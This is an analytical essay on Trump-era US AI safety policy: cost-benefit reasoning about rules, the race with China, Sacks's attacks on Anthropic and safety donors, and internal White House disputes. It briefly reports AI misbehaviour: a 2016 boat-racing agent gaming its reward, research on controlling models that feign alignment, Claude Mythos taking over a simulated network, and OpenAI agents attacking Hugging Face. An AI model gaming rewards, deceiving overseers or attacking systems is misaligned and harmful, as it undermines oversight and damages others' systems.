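An official who thinks the yearly chance of disaster is 0.2% and a safety advocate who thinks it is 5% disagree about the danger by a factor of 25. Yet by the top row, both should support the $100 million rule, because both estimates are above 0.1%, and oppose the $10 billion rule, because both are below 10%. Two people who agree that the chance is 1% will vote against each other if one believes the rule will cost $100 million and the other believes it will cost $10 billion. They may well think they disagree about AI, when they actually disagree about the cost of the rule.

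Much of the public argument over "doomers" is therefore about *C* and *r*. Estimates of the danger still matter at the extremes. Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% in total is too low to justify even the cheap rule, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's, above 95%, would justify almost any rule that worked. If the loss were $10 trillion, as in earlier examples, every threshold in the table would be ten times lower.

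Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this approach. They think that *p* has no sound basis and that it is uncertain even whether a policy would help or harm. The first objection applies less to the table than to a forecast, because the reader only has to judge whether the danger is above or below a threshold. Anyone who rejects the rule without making that judgment is in effect treating the danger as below the threshold. Their second objection is stronger. If a ban on open models made biological attacks slightly less likely but left hospitals dependent on one fragile system, *r* could be negative, and the ban would be a bad idea even if it cost nothing. Rules can also restrict liberty, which is hard to measure in dollars. Both points are strong arguments against licensing and bans, but much weaker ones against reporting requirements.

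The table understates the value of reporting rules, however, because reports don't prevent harm directly but improve later decisions. Suppose a government is considering the $10 billion rule in the top row and thinks there is a 95% chance that the danger is zero and a 5% chance that it is 20% a year. The average danger is 1%, so the government should reject the rule. But if it learned that the danger was 20%, the rule would bring $20 billion in benefits for $10 billion. A 5% chance of that $10 billion gain is worth $500 million a year. A reporting scheme that cost $100 million would therefore be worth having if it revealed the truth at least one time in five and somebody acted on what it revealed. At the $1 million a year that Commerce estimated for Biden's rule, one time in 500 would be enough.

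Transformer's 2026 article *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reviews a federal bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year, require transparency much like SB 53's, and make frontier developers hire independent auditors licensed by the government. The auditors would judge both whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed them. Ball had worked on a similar idea with the non-profit Fathom before he joined the White House. He wanted private auditors partly because he thought a government regulator would be easier to capture.

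### Would rules hand the lead to China?

The race claim is the administration's most effective answer to all this, because if a safety rule let China overtake the United States, the harm would far exceed the hours spent on paperwork. The R Street Institute argued that overregulating Western companies "opens the door for autocratic governments to fill the void". The claim holds for a given rule only if the rule slows American laboratories by a meaningful amount, Chinese laboratories don't face a similar drag, and the American lead is small enough to lose.

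The lead is small. In June 2025 David Sacks put it at three to six months. In August 2026 *AI 2027*'s forecasters put it at about four months, though they suspected it was larger. Kapoor and Narayanan write that frontier capabilities reach the public within "at most a few months", though they don't measure this delay.

It is far less clear how much a rule would slow anyone. Neither R Street's commentary nor the speeches and orders that it defended estimated the delay in weeks or months. The size of the delay matters. If a rule slowed American research by 1% and nothing else changed, the United States would lose about four days a year, and a hypothetical four-month lead would last more than 30 years. If the rule slowed research by 25%, the same lead would be gone in 16 months. Biden's reporting rule would have taken each company about 333 hours a year, which is about 0.02% of the two million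 hours that a laboratory with 1,000 staff works. Filling in a form also uses no computing power, and Ball expects a shortage of computing power to limit AI companies for at least five years.

Requiring approval before training or release would be different, because a six-month wait before each new model could easily set companies back by more than the whole lead. The 30-day assessment that Trump requested in June 2026 falls in between, though a company can continue research while the government assesses a finished model.

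Europe is R Street's main evidence that rules cause countries to fall behind. It has more AI rules than the United States and far fewer leading AI companies. But R Street says Europe squandered its chances over the past quarter-century, and the EU's AI Act, which only took effect in August 2024, can't have caused a decline that began 20 years earlier. Older rules on privacy and online business may have contributed, as R Street argues, but so might less venture capital or smaller national markets, and we can't separate these causes by looking at one continent's history.

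China is a poor fit for the theory. Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their 15 policies in February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | Fully in place | Partly in place | Only proposed, in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |

China, for example, required developers to register models and the United States didn't, yet Chinese companies came close to the frontier. The number of rules is a poor measure of how burdensome they are, and the Chinese government has its own reasons for wanting to know what chatbots tell people. Still, anyone who believes a registration requirement would cripple American companies needs to explain why it hasn't crippled Chinese ones.

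Trump's first 19 months provide a rough test. If Biden's order had seriously slowed the United States, removing it should have increased the country's lead. Estimates from June 2025 and August 2026 suggest that the lead barely changed. This is weak evidence, because the estimates used different methods and chip exports, the spread of open models and many other things also changed in that time, but it does not support the race claim.

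Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition forces governments to neglect safety. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because an accident hurts the country that has it. They make the same point about self-driving car companies: Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry, while Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and was set to close in 2025. But their argument is about accidents with AI products, and they explicitly leave out military AI, which is a large part of what officials mean when they talk about China. The argument also fits misuse badly, since a virus that escapes doesn't stay in the country that was careless.

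A safety rule could protect the American lead. Casper's list includes a requirement that developers document their security, and if a thief copied a frontier model's parameters, the four-month advantage would quickly disappear. The research organisation RAND describes five races in AI: to develop the most advanced systems, to use them in the armed forces, to spread them through the economy, to dominate the world market, and to manage the risk of large-scale harm. A country that won the first four might not consider itself the winner if it suffered a catastrophe.

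## How did officials describe safety advocates, and was it accurate?

Officials warned that safety rules would help China, and they usually described the people asking for those rules in unflattering terms, David Sacks most often. Between May 2025 and September 2026 he portrayed safety advocates as a cult, a company trying to crush its competitors, a network paid by rich donors, and political operators. He was right that a few donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic risk and that some of them invested early in Anthropic. But he offered no good evidence that the warnings were insincere, and in 2025 Anthropic was unusual among the large AI companies in asking for rules.

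### From "an agenda" to "orchestrated"

Sacks gave the most careful version early, on the *All-In* podcast in May 2025. He said that runaway superintelligence and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. He accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of choosing the most sensational version of each concern, citing the company's warnings about biological weapons, and said he saw "an agenda" behind this. A listener could accept either his claim about the risks or his claim about Amodei's motive without accepting the other. The quotations come from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile.

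In June, Sacks brought up the "doomer cult" while talking about jobs at an Amazon conference in Washington. According to Struyk's report, he faulted the cult for supporting restrictive regulation, underestimating economic growth and overestimating unemployment. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

Sacks's August post about failed "Doomer narratives" was mainly a claim about risk, but in October he again questioned safety advocates' motives. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy and one of its co-founders, had published an essay about his fears. According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's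 AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, thought this frustration had been building for months. 404 Media reported that Sacks also accused the company of "woke AI".

In November 2025, Sacks blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money" for the public's distrust of AI. He had left his White House post by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Sacks told CBS News that the reaction was "becoming a panic" and that political actors had a reason to amplify it in an election season, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. That week he also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

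Other officials did less of this. Michael Kratsios came closest when he spoke at the Security Council and listed existential risk among "ideological fixations." In Paris, JD Vance hinted that firms asking for rules wanted to protect themselves.

| Portrait | Sacks's words | What a listener may conclude without looking at the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Irrational believers | "Doomer cult" | The forecasts rest on faith, so the arguments aren't worth reading |
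| Self-interested incumbents | "Regulatory capture strategy" | Fear is a way to beat competitors, so the danger is invented |
| A paid network | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Hundreds of groups are really a few donors talking |
| Political opponents | "Woke AI", an election-season "panic" | Taking the warnings seriously helps the other party |

The descriptions of safety advocates as cult believers and as cynics don't fit together very well. A believer thinks the danger is real, while a company that spreads fear for profit presumably doesn't, or at least doesn't care. A movement can contain both kinds of people, but if Sacks calls Amodei both a cynic and a cult member, he has to choose which description applies to any particular warning.

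### Is it a cult?

The essay that provoked Sacks is unusually emotional for a company executive's writing. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) published remarks he had made at a conference in Berkeley. He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we have turned on the light and the creatures are real. He said he was "deeply afraid".

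Clark gave reasons for his concern. In 2016, he and Amodei had trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat drove in circles to hit a high-scoring barrel repeatedly, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks today's language models have the same basic problem, since their makers also reward a rough measure of what they want. He added that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of recognising its own situation, and that AI was writing useful parts of the software for its successors but was not yet improving itself.

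The boat is good evidence that this problem is real. Clark is less convincing when he writes that an "increasingly self-aware" system will "surely eventually" have its own ideas about its design. He doesn't justify "surely", and he says in a preface that his argument doesn't depend on whether models are really self-aware. A sceptic could reasonably call the essay overheated. But the label "cult" fits poorly, because Clark calls himself an optimist about making AI safe, says that success isn't certain, and wants the industry to spend less time preaching its own theories and more time listening to unions and churches.

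Clark was predicting a crisis and arguing that transparency rules should be ready beforehand when he said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". The sentence probably looked bad to the White House, because it could be read as looking forward to a crisis. Clark also made a claim about other people's motives, saying that some were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool. He named nobody and gave no figures, so his claim is no better supported than the "doomer cult" label.

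Sacks has better evidence for his portrayal of safety advocates as a cult in the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher he cited in November. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects old forum posts by effective altruists. Several advised talking about malaria nets in public and discussing AI only with committed members. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the movement's other causes mattered only because they brought people to "the actual plot". Jan Kulveit, who runs a summer programme, wrote in 2018 that the gap between the movement's public message and its insiders' views resembled, with some exaggeration, "a conspiracy or a church".

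This is a serious criticism of how the movement recruited people. Some members agreed, and a 2019 guide for its organisers warned that newcomers might feel tricked. But the same posts make it very hard to believe that the fear is fake. Many of the people Weiss-Blatt quotes were hiding a sincere worry, years before Anthropic existed or anyone could profit from AI safety rules. Matthew Adelstein answered the cult charge by joking to Roytburg that he would like to see the cult that saves 50,000 lives a year.

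### Does Anthropic gain from the rules it wants?

According to Fortune (2026), the regulatory capture charge is that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and so gets rid of startups and open models. This would work only if the rules hurt competitors more than Anthropic, which we can check against the main rule Anthropic supported in 2025.

SB 53, the California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols, exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. Anthropic's own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold. The law covers Anthropic and its big rivals but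 exempts smaller companies, so it is poorly suited to crushing startups.

The best version of the charge is that Anthropic gains from safety laws in subtler ways. It already had a published safety policy, so a law requiring one created almost no new work for it but some for its rivals. It also markets itself as the careful company, so a law that treats care as important is good advertising. These advantages are real but small, and they come at the expense of companies like Google, not the "startup ecosystem".

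Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the rush of state laws is weaker still. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, but so did 99 senators. Struyk noted that the moratorium would also have blocked laws against hiring discrimination and sexual deepfakes, which states had reason to want regardless of Anthropic's warnings about superintelligence.

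Amodei's statement also included a weak argument, that harming startups would make no sense because Anthropic works with tens of thousands of them. Those startups are customers, and a company can value its customers while hoping for fewer competitors. A startup that runs a free open model instead of paying for Claude is a lost sale. But Amodei also listed a $200 million defence contract, praise for the AI Action Plan and support for more power plants, which are hard to reconcile with a campaign against the administration. Clark told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

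Amodei responded to the charge of political bias by citing a January 2025 study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than most of its competitors' models. This is decent evidence against the "woke AI" charge, since the institute had no obvious reason to flatter the company. The study tested an older model, though, and Amodei admitted that no model is balanced in every reply.

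The other large companies mostly took the opposite position. Semafor reported that Anthropic had broken with its rivals by pushing for safety regulation. In March 2025, in comments on what became the AI Action Plan, OpenAI and Google both asked for federal policy to override state AI laws. Only one of the biggest companies asked for safety rules, which is strange if such rules help incumbents so much. The accusation would have been fairer in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that it should license the most powerful models.

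The charge of regulatory capture may also fit Anthropic's later proposals better. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan for a new body to test and approve models before release. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were behind it. Waiting for approval does favour companies with enough money to wait, so the plan is a stronger reason to worry about capture than SB 53. Fortune replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation, which is true, though aircraft makers and drug companies are also mostly very large.

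### What the $1 billion counts

Sacks's claim about a paid network relied on Weiss-Blatt's estimate that donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Roytburg lists the main ones as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX and is now in prison for fraud. Weiss-Blatt thinks Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. (It has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.)

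Weiss-Blatt showed some of her arithmetic in a post on X, which survives in *Test Information Space*, a collection of saved links. Two earlier summaries of public data had arrived at $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million that went to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gives about $1.2 billion or $1.5 billion. (She wrote $1.1 billion for the lower figure.)

So one institution accounts for roughly half of the total, and most of its money seems to come from a single gift. In 2021 Buterin made what Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls a "large and unconditional donation" in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, he expected the institute to get $10–25 million for the coins, but it got about $500 million. If we use $500 million instead of $665 million, the total is still between $1 billion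 and $1.4 billion, so Sacks's figure holds up.

Sacks's description of the donation is less accurate. Buterin gave at least 20 times as much as he meant to, and he has since distanced himself from the institute, partly because it moved from a broad interest in existential risk towards political and cultural advocacy. His complaint supports Sacks in one way, since it confirms that some of the money went to campaigning. But Buterin gave half a billion dollars by accident and then objected to how the recipients used it, which is poor evidence of a coordinated plot.

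The $1 billion also includes all donor funding to "study or mitigate" the risk, so it counts research as well as persuasion. In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36.6 million for technical work on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their makers' aims, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It would be a stretch to call this work propaganda. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks", and that the foundation supports nonpartisan work on managing them.

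Other grants were meant to influence people. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described efforts to spread safety messages through paid influencers. Voters are entitled to know who pays for such things. Sacks would have been right to say that a handful of rich people have paid to make one view of AI more prominent.

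The money may not have caused the distrust. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that an online panic broke out in September 2026 because millions of people had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. If a billion dollars of propaganda had already turned Americans against AI with stories about extinction by November 2025, this shouldn't have been news to them ten months later. Weiss-Blatt calls the groups she mapped an "inflated ecosystem", which is perhaps a better description than an industrial complex, because there are hundreds of them but until recently most people hadn't heard what they were saying.

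Larger totals have appeared since. Pirate Wires put the 2025 spending of six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion. A 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, which Bubbles quotes from the New York Post, said a network of donors around Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion. Both totals probably include a lot of money that donors who worry about AI gave to other causes, such as malaria nets. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion since 2014 for all purposes, and about half of the $2 billion it plans to give in 2026 is for global health charities.

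### Money in politics

Spending on elections is easier to compare. The main vehicle is the super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money to support or oppose candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with them.

On the industry's side, Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers who launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has also blessed a separate midterm operation of more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that Sacks had launched an AI super PAC of his own, which may be the same operation.

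On the safety side, Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of this in a single donation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Since about a quarter of the money came from one AI company, it's fair to ask whether the group would support a rule that Anthropic disliked.

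By these figures, the industry's side has at least two and a half times as much money, although the comparison mixes pledges with money raised and leaves out smaller committees on both sides. Public First Action's organisers said a backlash against the industry's spending had helped them raise $20 million in ten days.

The Bull Moose Project's report would reverse the comparison. It counted more than $611 million in donations from the Coefficient network to candidates and political groups, and found that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. If the count is right, it's good evidence that the donors lean heavily towards one party. But Moskovitz was already giving tens of millions to Democrats in 2016, when hardly any voter had an opinion about AI, so the total is weak evidence of how much anyone spent on AI policy.

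It's also risky to treat concern about AI as a Democratic cause. Republicans voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium, and Amodei cited the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley in support of limits on chip sales to China. But *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a well-known Democratic donor, defended Anthropic against Sacks, which probably didn't help the company look neutral. Basu reports that people inside the AI companies now fear that any warning about catastrophic risk will sound like opposition to Trump. If that happens, officials will have made their description of safety advocates as political opponents more accurate by repeating it.

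### Was Coxon's resignation "orchestrated"?

*Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by amuse on X that sides with Sacks, makes the fullest case for this claim. Coxon posted his resignation on a little-used account at 8:04 on a Tuesday evening, 18 minutes after The Wall Street Journal published its story about it. Within 15 minutes of the post, three professional safety advocates had shared it, including Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. A fund associated with Tallinn had recommended grants in 2025 to two of their organisations: more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and $516,000 for Encode AI. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was among the investors.

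The timing shows that somebody briefed a newspaper in advance, and it's reasonable to suspect that a few advocates also knew. People who resign in protest often arrange this because they want others to notice. The timing is much weaker evidence that anyone else had the idea for the resignation or paid for it. *Follow the Power* concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, reports that Coxon replied "Not at all" when asked whether he had worked with third parties. Bolt also found that Coxon had once received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. The link is worth disclosing, but a researcher at a leading AI company could earn that amount within weeks.

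The article makes a better point about the content of Coxon's warning. He revealed no hidden document or accident, and when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He was predicting what competition might push companies to do, and we should judge his warning as a forecast.

Other people's support for that forecast doesn't depend on who planned the post. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic expected to go public that month or the next. I can't easily think of a marketing strategy in which a senior employee tells future investors this, and nobody has proposed one.

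Sacks told CBS that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI might end humanity, and that he should explain how to make it safe or "step aside". This is his best argument against Anthropic, and some safety advocates have made it for years. Unlike the charge of fear-mongering, it assumes that Amodei means his warning. Anthropic usually answers that others will build the technology anyway, so a careful company should be among the leaders, which is much like the White House's argument about the race with China.

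### Sacks's own interests

Three of the four descriptions would fit Sacks's side about as well as they fit his opponents. He is a venture capitalist with money in technology companies, his political allies have raised over $100 million, and his friends support one another. According to Basu, he and his *All-In* co-host David Friedberg sit on the president's science council with Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. After Coxon resigned, the hosts spent much of their next episode calling the reaction an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

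Government ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency in March and one for AI. According to the March waiver, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, including $85 million that was directly his.

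In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, and said at least 449 were in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. It reported that his filings didn't give the value of these holdings. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said the claim that he had a conflict of interest was false and that government work had cost him money.

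Both sides have a point. Almost every software company now claims some tie to AI, so 449 is probably too high, and selling $200 million of investments is more than most critics of the industry have had to do. But a person with stakes in hundreds of small technology companies gains from light regulation and cheap open models, the two policies Sacks pushed hardest. He may well have believed in both before he had any money at stake. People often invest in what they believe in, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, who put money into Anthropic.

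White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the closeness to industry, telling Basu that Trump listens to many experts and that his open communication with technology leaders had helped widen America's lead.

### When a motive matters

It is easy to invent motives for other people's warnings. Sacks thinks AI companies talk about catastrophe to get regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks they do it to avoid regulation, by filling the debate with future dangers when lawmakers might act on present ones. The same warnings can hardly serve both purposes, and each explanation sounds plausible to people who already distrust the companies for other reasons.

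Motives are more useful for deciding which statements deserve extra weight. Take again a danger that you think is 5% likely. Someone who profits from alarm would warn you 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the warning should move you only to about 7%. Someone who loses money by warning you might do so 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it weren't. That warning should move you to about 34%. (The numbers are invented.)

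Statements that go against the speaker's interests are stronger evidence, so Hubinger's remark about Anthropic having no plan carries more weight than an Anthropic press release. Similarly, when Sacks said in May 2025 that superintelligence beyond our control was a legitimate worry, his statement carried more weight than the same words from Clark would have, because Sacks had strong reasons not to say it.

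## Did officials agree with one another, and did they change their minds?

In the month that Sacks called runaway superintelligence a legitimate worry, JD Vance took it at least as seriously in an interview. Officials differed about catastrophic risk in 2025 more than their slogans suggest, and those differences led to a fight over policy in 2026. By December 2026 the administration had adopted several precautions that went beyond its 2025 plan. Officials justified them mainly by national security, especially the danger of hacking. Trump's public position had barely changed.

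### Vance on whether America could pause

In *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American company loses control of its own AI. In *AI #117*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered this a good surprise.

Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. This was a marked change from Paris, where he had treated worry about safety as a distraction from winning. In Rome he didn't dismiss the idea of a pause, but he doubted whether one country could safely pause alone.

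Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both countries race, 8% if only America pauses and 2% if both pause. Pausing alone would lower the risk by two percentage points and give China the lead, while pausing together would lower it by eight points without either country falling behind. An official who believes this can refuse to pause alone and still strongly want a treaty. His position is closer to that of Yoshua Bengio, who asked the Security Council for verifiable agreements, than to Vance's three months earlier.

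Vance, who was in a position to help write the rules on AI, also told Douthat that the American government wasn't well placed to give moral leadership on the technology, and that he hoped the Church would.

### Trump's remark and Ball's method

Trump said much less about the danger. At the UN on 23 September 2025 he asked countries to stop developing biological weapons and proposed an AI system to check that they were keeping to the treaty that bans them. He remarked that AI could be dangerous as well as one of the greatest things ever. Two months earlier, in the AI Action Plan, his staff had worried that AI could help someone make a pathogen. AI could both help make pathogens and help enforce the ban, and a working system would be valuable because the treaty has no inspectors. But someone who heard only the speech wouldn't have learned that the White House thought AI might make the problem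 worse.

Dean Ball, the plan's lead writer, recorded his interview with 80,000 Hours the next day, the same day Michael Kratsios spoke to the Security Council. Ball looks for measures that a government is unlikely to regret whichever forecast comes true. He argues that many precautions against catastrophe also make ordinary products more reliable or reduce existing harms, such as chatbots' part in teenage suicides.

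If Ball approached the plan that way, it helps explain why an administration that mocked doomers published it. Officials can support research into why models behave as they do whether they dismiss extinction as a fantasy or worry about it. The signatures of Sacks, Kratsios and Marco Rubio would therefore be poor evidence of what each man thought about the risk.

### The Senate vote and the order that followed

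Republicans in Congress split more openly, over whether states could regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the idea in the Senate and tied it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in the amendment that removed the freeze on 1 July.

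The 99–1 vote to remove the freeze overstates the opposition to it, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Still, several prominent figures on the right did oppose the freeze, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary. They talked mostly about children, artists and states' rights.

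Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia came closer to the subject of catastrophe. She said she had voted for the House bill without knowing that it contained the freeze, and would have voted no if she had known, because nobody could know what AI would be capable of in ten years. She concluded from this uncertainty that Congress shouldn't rule out regulation for a decade, whereas people who want to wait for evidence conclude from it that governments shouldn't write rules yet. Her conclusion is easier to defend, because a ten-year freeze would have stayed in force even if alarming evidence had arrived in the second year, unless Congress repealed it.

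After the defeat in the Senate, Trump pursued the same goal without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, which Cruz had also used as leverage. He justified the order with claims about cost and the AI race, chiefly that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. He did soften his position by exempting child protection from the national law that he wanted Congress to pass, presumably with critics like Blackburn in mind.

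An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority" to eliminate such laws, and by late November 2026 Congress had not passed a statute eliminating them. Legal pressure may still have helped weaken Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that, in EPIC's view, dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits probably don't fully explain the change.

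### Mythos and the order that Trump scrapped

In 2026 the dispute moved inside the White House. Much of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal in September, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Anonymous sources usually favor one side of the dispute they describe, and several of these seem to have wanted more oversight, so their account deserves some caution.

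They described alarm in the spring, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, the model that took over a simulated company network in British tests. A senior official called it a "red flashing light", and staff held calls around the clock for days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-led attacks would wreak havoc on the banks. Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross often pushed for more scrutiny of AI companies. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged Trump to keep regulation light.

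Sacks was no longer AI czar by then, though accounts differ over when he left. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* dates his departure to May, while the Journal dates it to March. March is almost certainly right, because The Week's *AI*, a digest of press comment from May 2026, quotes a Verge article in which Tina Nguyen already looked back on a March departure. She could hardly have done that if he had just left.

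The reason Sacks left is less clear. Nguyen wrote that the White House had pushed him out, while El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that his temporary appointment ran out. Both could be true if the White House made little effort to keep him. He became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, and later events suggest that he kept much of his influence.

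In early May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to set up a working group on AI oversight, which might propose "a formal government review process" for new models before their release. Nguyen attributed the change to Mythos, other countries' new rules and Sacks's absence. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought the plan was stricter than the Biden policies that Trump had criticised. Biden's officials had also tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, but under voluntary agreements, so whether the plan was stricter depends on whether the new review would have been compulsory.

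Trump scrapped the order that month. Wiles told colleagues that Sacks had talked Trump out of it in a last-minute call, according to the Journal's sources. Her team had spent months on the order and consulted executives across the industry. She and Bessent kept pressing, and Trump later signed a slimmer version, presumably the June order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release.

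Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department acted more forcefully on 12 June, when his office ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off foreigners' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to the Democrats, reports that Anthropic blocked everyone because it couldn't check its users' citizenship, and that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning. On 13 June, Sacks publicly defended the administration.

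Almost exactly a year earlier, Lutnick had complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". He could argue that he had objected to routine rules, whereas this was an emergency. Even so, the affected company might have preferred routine rules to having to withdraw two products within a couple of hours.

In August Trump also rejected a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded body to set AI standards, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The Journal's sources say that many executives liked the idea, but that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk separately warned Trump that it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is the regulatory capture argument again, and it may well be correct, but Zuckerberg and Musk compete with those companies, Huang supplies them, and all three men had their own interest in Trump's decision.

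### "The robots will not be taking over"

Trump became more dismissive in public in September 2026, when he called the warnings a "hoax". On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned in to a live recording of the *All-In* podcast, where Huang and Sacks were on stage. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

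In one day, Trump made a claim about motives, made a claim about the AI race, and flatly denied the risk. Neither Vance nor Kratsios had gone that far in their 2025 speeches. Trump's denial came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the Journal, that incident had left some of his own officials afraid of out-of-control models. The Journal's sources also said his aides had had little success convincing him that AI has significant downsides.

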